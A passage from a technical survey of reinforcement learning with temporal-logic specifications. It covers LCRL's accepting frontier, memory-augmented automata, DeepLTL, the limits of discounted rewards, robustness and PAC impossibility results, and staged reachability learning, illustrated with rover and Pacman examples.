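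$$P^{\otimes}\big((s,q),a,(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P(s,a,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L(s')$ is the label of the new cell and $\delta$ gives the automaton's next state. Each possible jump becomes an extra action. It leaves the rover where it is and changes the automaton state with probability 1. The agent then learns when to place its bet in the same way as it learns when to turn left.

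The program stores the current automaton state and updates it after each move by reading the new label, so it never has to build the product and LCRL can remain model-free. The size of the product still matters because the learner has to try actions in each of its states. A grid of 1,600 cells with a five-state automaton gives up to 8,000 product states.

LCRL ends the episode when the automaton enters a non-accepting sink component, because the automaton can then no longer accept and further exploration is useless. Hasanbeig and colleagues define this component as a largest possible group of states that can all reach one another and that shares no state with at least one accepting set. They say the automaton cannot leave such a group, but their printed definition omits that condition. An implementation must include it, because otherwise $q_1$ in the "A and then B" automaton would count as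 a sink and every episode would end before the first move.

### The accepting frontier

If every visit to an accepting set earned a reward, a patrolling rover could sit at A and collect rewards forever. LCRL prevents this with the accepting frontier $\mathbb{A}$, a list of the accepting sets that the run has yet to visit in the current round. At the start, the list contains all of them. Each step then goes as follows:

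1. The agent takes an action in $(s,q)$ and the program finds the next pair $(s',q')$.
2. The agent receives a fixed positive reward $r_p$ if $q'$ belongs to a set on the frontier, and 0 otherwise.
3. The program removes that set from the frontier. If it was the last one, a new round begins with every set except the one just visited.
4. Q-learning updates its estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in $(s,q)$:

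$$Q(s,q,a)\leftarrow Q(s,q,a)+\mu\Big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',q',a')-Q(s,q,a)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward from step 2 and $\mu$ is the learning rate. After many episodes, the policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each product state. Whether this policy also has the highest possible satisfaction probability depends on the discounting.

The rule published in 2018 fails when there is only one accepting set, as in "A and then B". Removing that set empties the frontier, and the new round also starts empty, so the agent earns only one reward. The 2023 version adds a condition that keeps a single set on the frontier.

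### Patrolling A and B without entering C

The formula $\Box\Diamond A \wedge \Box\Diamond B \wedge \Box\neg C$ asks the rover to visit A and B forever and never enter C. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, give an automaton for it with two states. It stays in $x_0$ as long as the rover avoids C and moves permanently to $x_1$ if the rover enters C. Its accepting sets contain transitions instead of states:

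$$F_A=\{(x_0,\{A\},x_0),\ (x_0,\{A,B\},x_0)\},\qquad F_B=\{(x_0,\{B\},x_0),\ (x_0,\{A,B\},x_0)\}.$$

The middle entry is the label the automaton reads. If no cell belongs to both sites, the label $\{A,B\}$ never occurs. The automaton is deterministic throughout, so it needs no jumps.

Suppose the rover's labels are A, A, B, B, A and each reward is 1. LCRL's frontier rule gives:

| Step | Label | Frontier before | Reward | Frontier after |
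|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $F_A, F_B$ | 1 | $F_B$ |
| 2 | A | $F_B$ | 0 | $F_B$ |
| 3 | B | $F_B$ | 1 | $F_A$ |
| 4 | B | $F_A$ | 0 | $F_A$ |
| 5 | A | $F_A$ | 1 | $F_B$ |

Staying at a site earns nothing, so the rover has to alternate.

On the run A, B, C, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The third label sends the automaton to $x_1$, which has no accepting transitions, and the episode ends. The rover loses the rewards it could have earned later, but it gets no separate penalty for entering C.

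Hasanbeig and colleagues also claim that if no policy can satisfy the formula, LCRL finds the one that comes closest, meaning that its runs visit the most accepting sets. This measure of closeness can be weak for a patrol. If a wall cuts off B, the rover gets a reward of 1 for its first visit to A, and the frontier then contains only $F_B$ forever, so a rover that keeps returning to A gets no more reward than one that visits A once and stays elsewhere.

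### Memory that the learner cannot see

The frontier records which site the rover visited last, but the product state does not. Suppose the rover is at a junction between the two sites and the automaton is in $x_0$. Moving to A earns 1 if the rover last visited B and 0 if it last visited A, although the cell, the automaton state and the action are the same. The reward therefore depends on more than the current product state and action, so it is not Markov. This violates an assumption of the convergence proof for Q-learning.

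Oura and colleagues show that this can make learning fail, using an example in which a robot moves among eight rooms and a corridor. The robot must keep entering two of the rooms from the corridor and never enter four of the others. In the corridor the product state is always the same, so a deterministic policy always heads for the same room. Q-learning normally selects a single best action in each state, and with the frontier reward it produced such a policy and failed the task. A policy that chose between the two required rooms at random would satisfy the formula with probability 1.

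Oura and colleagues add the missing memory to the automaton as a vector with one bit for each accepting set. A bit switches on when the run visits its set, and all the bits switch off once every set has been visited. The patrol automaton grows from two states to four: three copies of $x_0$, with the bits 00, 10 and 01, and a single $x_1$. It accepts the same runs as before, but now the product state determines the reward. Using this automaton, the robot learned to alternate between the two rooms.

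The two methods can give different rewards for the same run because they begin a new round differently. LCRL leaves out the set just visited, while the memory vector makes every set available again. On A, A, B, B, A, LCRL gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the memory vector gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fourth step earns a reward with the memory vector because staying at B counts as the first visit of the next round. Total rewards from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

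A simpler remedy is an automaton with a single accepting set, which fixes the order of the visits. A rover that reaches the second site first then gets no credit for it. In Oura and colleagues' test, the agent learned to satisfy the formula with both versions, but it learned faster with the memory vector. With $n$ accepting sets, the memory vector requires about $(2^n-1)/n$ times as many states as the fixed order, which is 1.5 times as many for two sites and about 102 times as many for ten. A fixed order may therefore be better when there are many sites.

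*Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) stores the frontier in the automaton state. It describes the same reset as LCRL, but its printed formula delays the reset until the next accepting visit, which receives no reward. On the run A, B, A, B and so on, only the first visit to A would be rewarded. An implementation should reset the frontier immediately.

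Cai and colleagues also deal with the walled-off site. Their agent may move the automaton forward as if it had read a different label, with a penalty equal to the number of propositions by which that label differs from the real one. If B is out of reach, the rover can keep visiting A and is penalized each time it treats some other cell as B, so it has a reason to continue the part of the patrol it can do.

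The 2023 paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues includes a proposition that the frontier depends only on the current automaton state, which would make the extra memory unnecessary. The two-state automaton is a counterexample because it stays in $x_0$ while the frontier changes. The proof assumes that a run satisfies the "always" parts of a formula in a fixed order, but the rover can reach A and B in either order.

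For their own patrol experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues use a three-state automaton. Two states branch on whether the rover is at B and the third on whether it is at A, so the state records which site comes next. LCRL can therefore work with one automaton and fail with another for the same formula. A designer who does not want to inspect each automaton can always add the memory bits.

### Grids and Pacman

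In 2018 Hasanbeig and colleagues tested LCRL on two 40-by-40 versions of their slippery grid world. One task was to reach a target while avoiding unsafe cells, and another also required visiting an intermediate area first. The published routes, produced after 200 episodes and 400,000 steps of learning, reach the target and avoid the unsafe cells. On one grid the route length settled only after about 400 episodes, so the policies behind the published routes may not have been final. A third task, to reach a target and stay there on a 3-by-3 grid with a trap along the top row, took 20 episodes and 1,000 steps.

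The Pacman task, with its two pieces of food, was harder. The ghosts chased Pacman 90% of the time and moved at random otherwise. After almost 20,000 episodes, LCRL had a stable winning policy that took about 25 steps per game. Plain Q-learning, with a reward only for winning, won occasionally. It had no automaton state to record which food Pacman had already eaten, so the comparison shows the value of that memory more than the value of the frontier reward. The LCRL policy may also be less reliable than "stable" suggests, because in similar Pacman tests in the 2023 paper, the trained policies had an estimated satisfaction probability of only 0.28 to 0.29 after 80,000 episodes or more.

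In the 2018 paper's best-known result, LCRL took 50 iterations to find the same routes for a patrol task on a 5-by-5 grid that an earlier Rabin-based method found in 600. The LDBA had three states and the Rabin automaton six, which gives products of 75 and 150 states. Halving the product is unlikely to explain the twelvefold gain by itself, because the earlier method also estimated transition probabilities and used a more complicated reward. In the 2023 paper, LCRL needed 500 episodes for this task with an LDBA and 1,000 with a Rabin automaton, so a factor of two is a better estimate of what the smaller automaton contributes here.

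### Continuous positions and actions

A table of Q-values cannot have an entry for every position of a rover when each position is a pair of real numbers. The 2023 version of LCRL instead uses separate neural networks for each automaton state. If the rover can choose among a few actions, each state has one network that estimates their returns, and LCRL trains the networks backwards from the accepting automaton states so that information about rewards reaches the earlier stages. If the actions are continuous too, each automaton state has an actor network that chooses the action and a critic network that estimates its return, and LCRL trains both with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

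Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried a single network with the automaton state as an extra input, and it performed poorly. They suggest that the network treated some automaton states as closer to each other than others. This explanation is convincing when the states are numbered 1, 2, 3, but less so for their other encoding, which gives each state a separate input and so puts all states at equal distances.

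The table shows how many episodes LCRL needed to converge with each kind of automaton, averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | LDBA states | Episodes with LDBA | Episodes with Rabin automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit four regions in order, 1,600 cells | 5 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Mars rover, continuous position and five actions | 3 | 50 | 170 |
| Cart with a pole to balance, shuttling between two zones | 4 | 100 | 420 |
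| Mars rover, a long series of checkpoints | 13 | 17,000 | timed out |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 7 | 400,000 | timed out |

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and return to open a door before scoring much, so random exploration rarely succeeds. Training took more than 4,000 minutes, or nearly three days. The trained agent unlocked a door, but the paper gives no success rate for the game.

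*Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lim, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the actor-critic version, describes the Mars tasks in more detail. The environment is a satellite image, and the rover is a point that picks a direction and moves a random distance. In the canyon Melas Chasma, the rover had to visit one group of sites and then another while avoiding steep ground. After 10,000 training episodes, it succeeded from 98.8% of landing positions, compared with 21.4% for standard DDPG without the automaton.

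At Victoria crater, the rover had to follow checkpoints along the rim. The shortest path between two of them crosses the crater, and a rover with only positive rewards kept taking it and falling in. Losing future rewards may deter an agent in theory, but in this case it was too weak a signal during training. Lim and colleagues added a negative reward for entering a sink, after which the rover learned to go around the crater and succeeded in all 200 test runs.

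### Reward machines

In a reward machine, the designer assigns a reward to each transition. The learner again works on pairs of environment and machine states. The patrol automaton with memory bits is already a reward machine, because every transition has a fixed reward of 0 or 1.

LCRL derives the rewards from the formula, so the designer cannot easily make a visit to A worth twice as much as one to B. With a reward machine, the designer sets the rewards directly and can make this change in a single edit, but then has to check that the intended behaviour still earns the highest return. An ordinary reward machine also lacks the jumps that an LDBA needs for a formula such as $\Diamond\Box\mathit{dock}$.

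In both approaches, the program knows how the machine responds to each label, so it can work out what one real move would have earned in every machine state and update all the corresponding Q-values. After a single step from the junction to A, the rover has learned something about every stage of the patrol. This works for off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

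### One policy for many formulas

LCRL trains a new policy for each formula. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, instead train one policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. Their method relies on the fact that different automata pose similar subtasks: reach a state with one of these labels, and avoid states with those. A series of such subtasks is a reach-avoid sequence,

$$\sigma=\big((A_1^+,A_1^-),(A_2^+,A_2^-),\dots\big),$$

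where $A_i^+$ contains the labels that move the automaton to the next state on the chosen path, and $A_i^-$ those that would move it anywhere else. For the patrol, one such sequence is "reach A while avoiding C, then reach B while avoiding C", repeated forever.

During training, the agent practises reach-avoid sequences and learns a policy and a value function that both take the sequence as an input. When it receives a new formula, the program

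1. translates the formula into an LDBA,
2. searches the automaton for every path from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state,
3. turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence,
4. picks the sequence with the highest estimated value from the rover's current position and follows it until the automaton state changes, then chooses again.

Many earlier methods for new formulas handled one subtask at a time, which can lead to poor routes. If the task is to visit a blue region and then a green one, the nearest blue region may be far from any green one. A policy that sees the whole sequence can pick a blue region on the way to a green one. The value function also helps with safety. If the agent must reach either green or yellow without touching blue, it should prefer yellow when blue regions surround the green one.

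Jackermeier and Abate report higher satisfaction probabilities and shorter completion times than earlier methods in several discrete and continuous environments. They describe their method as the first of its kind to both plan beyond the next subtask and handle endless tasks, such as patrols. Their training objective discounts every step so that the agent prefers to finish quickly. They accept that the resulting policy may have a slightly lower satisfaction probability.

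Lists of labels become unwieldy when many propositions can be true at once. With ten independent propositions, the condition "$a$ and not $c$" covers 256 different labels. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri et al., 2026) replaces each list with the shortest equivalent Boolean formula, here $a\wedge\neg c$. The network represents the propositions first, then combines them into clauses and the clauses into the whole formula. An agent that has learned to achieve $a$ and $b$ separately can then draw on both when it has to achieve $a\wedge b$. An attention mechanism also lets the agent consider later subtasks when it chooses how to complete the current one. This matters if, for example, the agent can achieve $a$ in several rooms, but one of them locks behind it and makes $b$ impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues report that their method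 significantly outperforms existing ones.

Tests in this area have become harder as well. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) adds longer sequences and more propositions to avoid to the formulas of earlier work. One of its test formulas is

$$\neg a\ \mathcal{U}\ \big(b\wedge(\neg c\ \mathcal{U}\ (d\wedge(\neg e\ \mathcal{U}\ f)))\big),$$

which means "reach $b$ without touching $a$, then $d$ without touching $c$, then $f$ without touching $e$".

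Such a policy can follow new combinations of familiar propositions, but not a proposition that was missing from training. If the designer wants the rover to avoid soft ground and no training task had a label for it, the rover needs further training. For a robot with one permanent task, LCRL avoids training on sequences that the robot will never need. Training a general policy makes more sense when the tasks change often and the list of propositions stays the same.

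## What learning from a formula can and cannot guarantee

Hasanbeig and colleagues state that if some policy can satisfy the formula, LCRL finds the one with the highest satisfaction probability. But LCRL maximises discounted reward, which can rank policies differently. In their proof, they treat a policy's discounted value as its satisfaction probability multiplied by a constant, for any discount factor, which would make the two rankings the same. The multiplier actually depends on how long the policy takes to earn reward.

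### A shortcut that beats a certain route

Suppose a rover has two routes to a target. The shortcut takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise the rover falls into a trap it can't leave. The detour takes 100 steps and always succeeds. A reward of 1 on arrival after $k$ steps is worth $\gamma^k$, which gives these values:

| Discount factor | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.00003 |
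| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.366 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.905 |

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the rover learns to take the shortcut, although the detour has the higher satisfaction probability. The supposedly constant ratio of discounted value to satisfaction probability is 0.99 for the shortcut and 0.366 for the detour. Giving the reward at every step after arrival multiplies both values by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the shortcut still ranks higher.

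Hasanbeig and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in their grid world and in Pacman. At that value, a shortcut that works half the time has a higher expected return than a route that always works but takes seven more steps.

Raising the discount factor above about 0.9989 fixes this example, because the detour then has the higher value. But at 0.999, a detour of 107 steps again has the lower value. Knowing the map doesn't solve the problem either, because delays also depend on the transition probabilities. If the safe route leads through a gate that opens with probability 0.0001 at each step, a rover that waits is certain to get through eventually, but at a discount factor of 0.999 the value of waiting is only about 0.09.

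Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for every set of transition probabilities, even if the states and actions are known. They start with an environment in which one action reaches the target at once and the other leads to a place with no way out. Any correct reward must give the first action a higher value by some margin. They then let the first action fail occasionally, and let the agent leave the other place for the target with a tiny probability at each step. The second action is now better, because it is certain to succeed eventually. But it succeeds so late that its discounted reward has hardly changed, so the first action still earns more. The proof covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run, so a more elaborate automaton doesn't help.

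For any given finite environment with a single reward for reaching the target, some discount factor is high enough that a policy maximizing discounted reward also maximizes the probability of reaching the target. This is because there are finitely many deterministic policies, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, each policy's value approaches its probability of reaching the target. But the designer can't calculate the required discount factor without the transition probabilities.

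### Rewards that favour frequent visits

Patrols have a second problem, which no discount factor solves. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The slow policy is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps. The fast policy has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and otherwise never makes any. The slow policy is better because it satisfies the specification with probability 1, rather than 0.5. But if every accepting transition earns the same reward, the fast policy earns at least five times as much on average at every discount factor.

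Discounted reward can separate policies that sometimes satisfy the formula from policies that never do. A run that violates the formula eventually stops earning rewards, so with $\gamma$ close enough to 1, a policy that satisfies it with positive probability has a higher expected return than one that never does. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, but their proof shows only that a suitable $\gamma$ exists. They count a policy as satisfying the formula if it does so with any positive probability, so the fast patrol qualifies.

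### Three repairs and the condition they share

The known repairs make the score depend on how many accepting visits a run makes and not on when it makes them. If $N$ is that number, possibly infinite, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\lambda^{N}\big],\qquad 0<\lambda<1 .$$

A run that satisfies the formula scores 1, however slow it is. A run that stops after $N$ visits scores $1-\lambda^N$, which is close to 0 if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1.

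Hahn and colleagues obtain this score by adding an end state. After each accepting visit, the run moves to the end state with probability $1-\lambda$, and the agent maximises its probability of reaching it. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes eventual discounting, which discounts only at steps with a positive reward. The first accepting visit then earns 1, the second $\lambda$, the third $\lambda^2$ and so on. Multiplying the total by $1-\lambda$ gives the same score.

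Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic published a third repair in 2020, which Alur and colleagues summarise. It uses two discount factors, $\gamma_1<\gamma_2<1$. In accepting states the reward is $1-\gamma_1$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_1$, while in all other states the reward is zero and the discount factor is $\gamma_2$. As $\gamma_2$ approaches 1, the value approaches the score above with $\lambda=\gamma_1$.

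| Reward scheme | Slow, certain patrol | Fast patrol that works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1 per accepting visit, $\gamma=0.99$ | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| Extra end state, $\lambda=0.99$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eventual discounting, $\lambda=0.99$, rescaled | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two factors, 0.99 and 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The second factor must be much closer to 1 than the first. With factors of 0.99 and 0.999, the slow patrol's value drops to 0.52, only slightly above the fast patrol's.

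All three repairs need $\lambda$ (or $\gamma_1$) to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Suppose each round of a patrol carries a 0.1% risk of a fatal rockfall. The patrol is certain to end eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. With $\lambda=0.99$ it scores 0.91, because the run usually reaches the end state before a rock falls. It would outscore a patrol that works forever with probability 0.9. With $\lambda=0.9999$ the score falls to 0.09. In general, $1-\lambda$ has to be well below the risk per round, and a designer who doesn't know the risk can't check this. Alur and colleagues note that practitioners choose a large default value.

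A large $\lambda$ has a drawback too, because it makes rewards rare. At $\lambda=0.9999$, a run makes 10,000 accepting visits on average before it reaches the end state. Alur and colleagues mention a later variant of the end-state method that rewards the agent more often and has a similar guarantee.

For a formula such as $\Diamond\mathit{target}$, the first two repairs give the exact satisfaction probability for any $\lambda$. Once the rover arrives, the automaton accepts forever, so $N$ is either zero or infinite. But if delay doesn't lower the score, waiting at the start scores the same as setting off, because the rover can always set off one step later. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action may break this tie by waiting at every step and never leave. The method with two discount factors avoids the tie because every step without a reward lowers the score slightly.

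### Nearly optimal reward is not enough

A learning algorithm works with estimates, so it normally finds a policy that is only nearly optimal. This does little harm for discounted reward, because if the estimated transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones, the best policy for the estimates is also nearly optimal for the true probabilities. Alur and colleagues call an objective with this property robust, but temporal-logic formulas don't have it.

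Suppose that a rover can stay on a ledge, which is safe, or cross a bridge, which always collapses. Staying satisfies $\Box\neg\mathit{crash}$ with probability 1. Now change both probabilities by one in a million, so that a rock hits the rover with that probability at each step on the ledge, and the bridge holds with that probability, after which the rover is safe for good. A rover that stays forever is certain to be hit eventually, so the best policy is to cross the bridge, which succeeds with probability one in a million. In the original environment, the rover always crashes under that policy.

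The change barely affects the discounted reward. With a reward of 1 for each safe step and $\gamma=0.99$, staying on the ledge is worth 100 before the change and 99.99 after it.

Alur and colleagues use a pair of environments with this property to rule out a large class of reward schemes. In these schemes, the designer may add an automaton, extra states such as the end state above, or random moves between them. A scheme is robust if every policy close enough to the best reward is also close to the best satisfaction probability. They prove that no robust scheme in this class turns safety or reachability formulas into discounted rewards for all environments. So even if a scheme has the right optimum, in some environments a policy can come arbitrarily close to the best reward and still fall well short of the best satisfaction probability.

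The theorem assumes that each step of the modified task uses at most a fixed number of steps in the real environment. Alur and colleagues leave open whether a scheme without such a limit could work, but note that it might be impractical because one simulated step could take arbitrarily long.

### Two environments that look the same

Even an algorithm that doesn't use rewards can give a PAC guarantee only for some formulas. Such a guarantee requires a number of samples, fixed in advance, after which the policy's satisfaction probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that this guarantee is possible if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps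 is enough to determine whether any run satisfies it.

The proof uses two environments. In the first, action 1 leads from the start to a good state with probability $p$, and action 2 leads from the start to a bad state with probability $p$. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment is the same except that the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot leave the good state or the bad state once it arrives, and its task is to reach the good one. In either environment, the agent succeeds with probability 1 if it keeps repeating the action that can lead to the good state, and always fails if it keeps repeating the other.

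Until the agent has left the start at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. In $N$ tries it leaves with probability at most

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the agent has about a 1% chance of telling the two environments apart in 10,000 tries. In the other 99% of cases it has to guess. Splitting its choices evenly doesn't help, because that policy succeeds half the time in both environments and is nearly optimal in neither. So in at least one environment, the agent learns a nearly optimal policy at most about 50.5% of the time.

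To be right with probability $1-\delta$ in both environments, the agent needs at least

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For 90% confidence that is about 1.6 million samples if $p$ is one in a million and 1.6 billion if it is one in a billion. Since $p$ can be as small as we like, no number fixed in advance is enough. This holds even for an algorithm that can sample any action in any state, without having to travel there.

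Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has a run whose verdict could still be reversed if the run continued differently, however long it has lasted. For $\Diamond\mathit{goal}$, one example is a run that has not yet reached the goal. They put the repeating part of this run at the start and the continuation that reverses the verdict behind one of the two exits. An agent that could learn the formula could then solve the original problem. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety formulas at about the same time.

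Existing algorithms show the predicted dependence on $p$. Yang and colleagues ran several of them, including those with the end state and with two discount factors, while lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples each algorithm needed for a 90% chance of coming within 0.1 of the optimum rose steeply as $p$ fell. The formula above gives a minimum of 16 samples at $p = 0.1$ and about 1,600 at $p = 0.001$.

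Discounted reward avoids the problem only because it gives little weight to outcomes that take a long time to reach. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p$ at one in a million, repeating the right action is worth only about 0.0001, so either action is nearly optimal. ApproPO's finite-round bound also concerns discounted measurements, in which rare or late crashes count for little. A convex constraint on the undiscounted probability of ever crashing has the same difficulty as $\Box\neg\mathit{crash}$.

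### Deadlines

The simplest way to recover a guarantee is to make the formula finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps settles whether it holds. Examples are "reach the target within 300 steps" and "don't crash in the next 300 steps". Yang and colleagues pair the environment with an automaton and turn such a formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already exist. The agent then doesn't need discounting, but its state has to include the time left, because a risky shortcut may become the best choice as the deadline approaches.

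A deadline changes the task. If the rover has only 50 steps, the 100-step detour is useless and the shortcut is the best route. If it has 300, the one-in-a-million exit matters so little that either action is acceptable. This may well be what the designer wants for a robot with a limited battery, but a specification such as "complete ten rounds in 3,000 steps" does not ensure that a patrol meant to run forever will complete an eleventh.

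### Assumptions about the environment

A designer who knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities can keep the original formula. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, an agent that tries an action $n$ times misses a given possible outcome with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, 459 tries reduce this probability to 1%. With $p_{\min}=10^{-6}$, the same confidence takes about 4.6 million tries of that one action.

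Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that has a PAC guarantee under this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a simulator whose random events were written by its designer, such as the slippery grid world. It is hard to justify for a physical robot, because nobody has measured the robot's rare failures.

Other algorithms assume a bound on the mixing time, which is how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Fu and Topcu (2014) give a guarantee under this assumption. In the example with two environments, the agent takes about $1/p$ steps on average to leave the start, so the learner can use a bound on this time to estimate roughly how long it has to look. The designer usually doesn't know this time either, and a safe overestimate makes training longer.

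An algorithm can also report the accuracy it has reached when its time runs out. Yang and colleagues give the example of a method by Ashok and colleagues (2019) that, for formulas like $\Diamond\mathit{target}$, returns a policy and an error bound. The bound can be as large as 1, in which case it gives no information about the policy.

### Average reward instead of discounted reward

Without any such knowledge, an algorithm can still promise to find an optimal policy eventually. Le and colleagues do this by replacing discounted reward with the long-run average per step,

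$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\Big].$$

If the rover earns 1 at every step after it reaches the target and 0 before, this average equals the probability that it ever gets there. The shortcut scores 0.9 and the detour scores 1, however long the detour is.

Other formulas are harder to translate into rewards. In an example from Le and colleagues, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A single visit has no effect on a long-run average, so a reward that depends only on the current transition can't distinguish one visit from none, though a reward machine with memory can. But Alur and colleagues show that for $\Box\Diamond a$, even a reward machine fails in some environments if its only input is labels, because a patrol with long gaps between visits produces almost the same labels as an abandoned one.

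Le and colleagues' construction therefore also reads the environment's state and records every transition the agent has seen. It uses these transitions to identify groups of states that appear to let the agent keep moving within them forever while satisfying the formula. It prescribes one action for each state in such a group and gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent follows the prescription, however rarely the accepting visits occur. If the agent deviates, the reward stops until the agent discovers a new transition. If the group has an exit the agent hasn't seen yet, the agent almost surely finds it eventually, and the construction then corrects the group.

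Under this reward, a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and the highest average reward equals the highest satisfaction probability. A policy within 0.01 of the highest average reward is therefore within 0.01 of the highest satisfaction probability. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Alur and colleagues, because average reward isn't robust either, and a tiny error in an estimated probability can still change which policy is best.

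Le and colleagues learn from average reward by solving a series of discounted problems. Round $k$ uses a discount factor of $1-1/k$, an accuracy of $1/k$ and a failure probability of $1/k^2$. These failure probabilities add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every learned policy is exactly optimal. If each step after arrival earns a reward of 1, every successful round from round 941 onwards produces a policy that takes the detour.

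The agent cannot tell when it has reached that round. The reward machine is also very large, because it needs a separate state for each set of transitions the agent may have seen. Twenty possible transitions give more than a million sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton. It is often realistic to assume the designer knows this on a grid, where a rover can only slip to a neighbouring cell.

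### Regret-free learning

Majumdar and colleagues (2025) seek a different guarantee in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications*. With a no-regret algorithm, the average shortfall against the best policy goes to zero. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that such an algorithm may still use a bad policy infinitely often. For example, it could fail in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). It would then fail in 100 of the first 10,000 episodes, or 1%, and this rate would keep falling toward zero even though the failures never stop.

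Regret directly measures the total number of failures, which matters to a company whose robots learn on the job. But a regret bound gives no assurance about the last policy, which is a problem for a designer who trains in simulation and deploys that policy. Drawing one of the past policies at random would give their average performance, as with ApproPO's mixed policies.

### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

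Palasamudram and colleagues start from the methods that need $p_{\min}$ and guess its value. Their algorithm covers reachability, the task of reaching a set of target states with the highest possible probability. In stage $k$ it sets its guess for $p_{\min}$, the permitted error and the permitted failure probability all to $1/2^k$. It then

1. simulates many runs, mostly with the previous stage's best actions and sometimes with random ones,
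2. estimates the transition probabilities from all the runs so far,
3. calculates a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the target from each state,
4. extracts a deterministic policy and moves on to the next stage.

The lower bound uses cautious estimates of the transition probabilities, and the upper bound assumes all the remaining probability leads to the target. Suppose the rover has tried the shortcut 1,000 times and succeeded 900 times. With a 1% error probability for each estimate, the margin is about 0.05, so the rover's chance of success lies between about 0.85 and 0.95.

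Loops need special treatment. If the rover can move back and forth between two cells, each cell's upper bound of 1 keeps the other's at 1. The algorithm therefore merges states among which the agent can circulate forever, once it has tried their actions often enough to be confident that it has missed no exit. LCRL's optional calculation of the highest satisfaction probability lacks this step. It starts most states at 1, so a cell where the rover can stay keeps the value 1 even if the target is out of reach. Hasanbeig and colleagues' results matched those of PRISM, a standard verification program, on the two grids they checked, but they won't match in every environment.

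Palasamudram and colleagues show that each stage has a PAC guarantee once $1/2^k$ is below the true $p_{\min}$. Once $1/2^k$ is also below the gap between the best deterministic policy and the next best, a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many later stages fail. In the shortcut example, the smallest transition probability and the gap between the routes are both 0.1, so both conditions hold from stage 4, where $1/2^k$ is 0.0625. Unlike a suitable discount factor, this stage doesn't depend on the length of the detour.

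The theorem of Le and colleagues states that all policies are exactly optimal from some round on. Palasamudram and colleagues say that Le and colleagues prove only that the policies' values converge, and they describe their own guarantee as stronger. The real advance is that the new analysis expresses the decisive stage in terms of the environment's probabilities, and that the algorithm has an implementation.

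Neither result gives a stopping rule. The worst-case gap between two policies is also extremely small. For ten states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the published bound is about $10^{-58}$, which would put the decisive stage at 193. Palasamudram and colleagues call the number of simulations in their proof "astronomically large" and use far fewer in practice, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the program they tested.

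They ran it ten times on each of nine standard verification benchmarks, with a limit of 36 hours on a single processor core. Five of them show the range of results:

| Benchmark | States | States seen | Best probability | Learned policy | Stages until stable | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSMA, a network protocol | 1,038 | 93.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569 million |
| Pacman | 498 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 10 million |
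| Dining philosophers | 956 | 46.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin, a mutual-exclusion algorithm | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Zeroconf, a network protocol | 670 | 14.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

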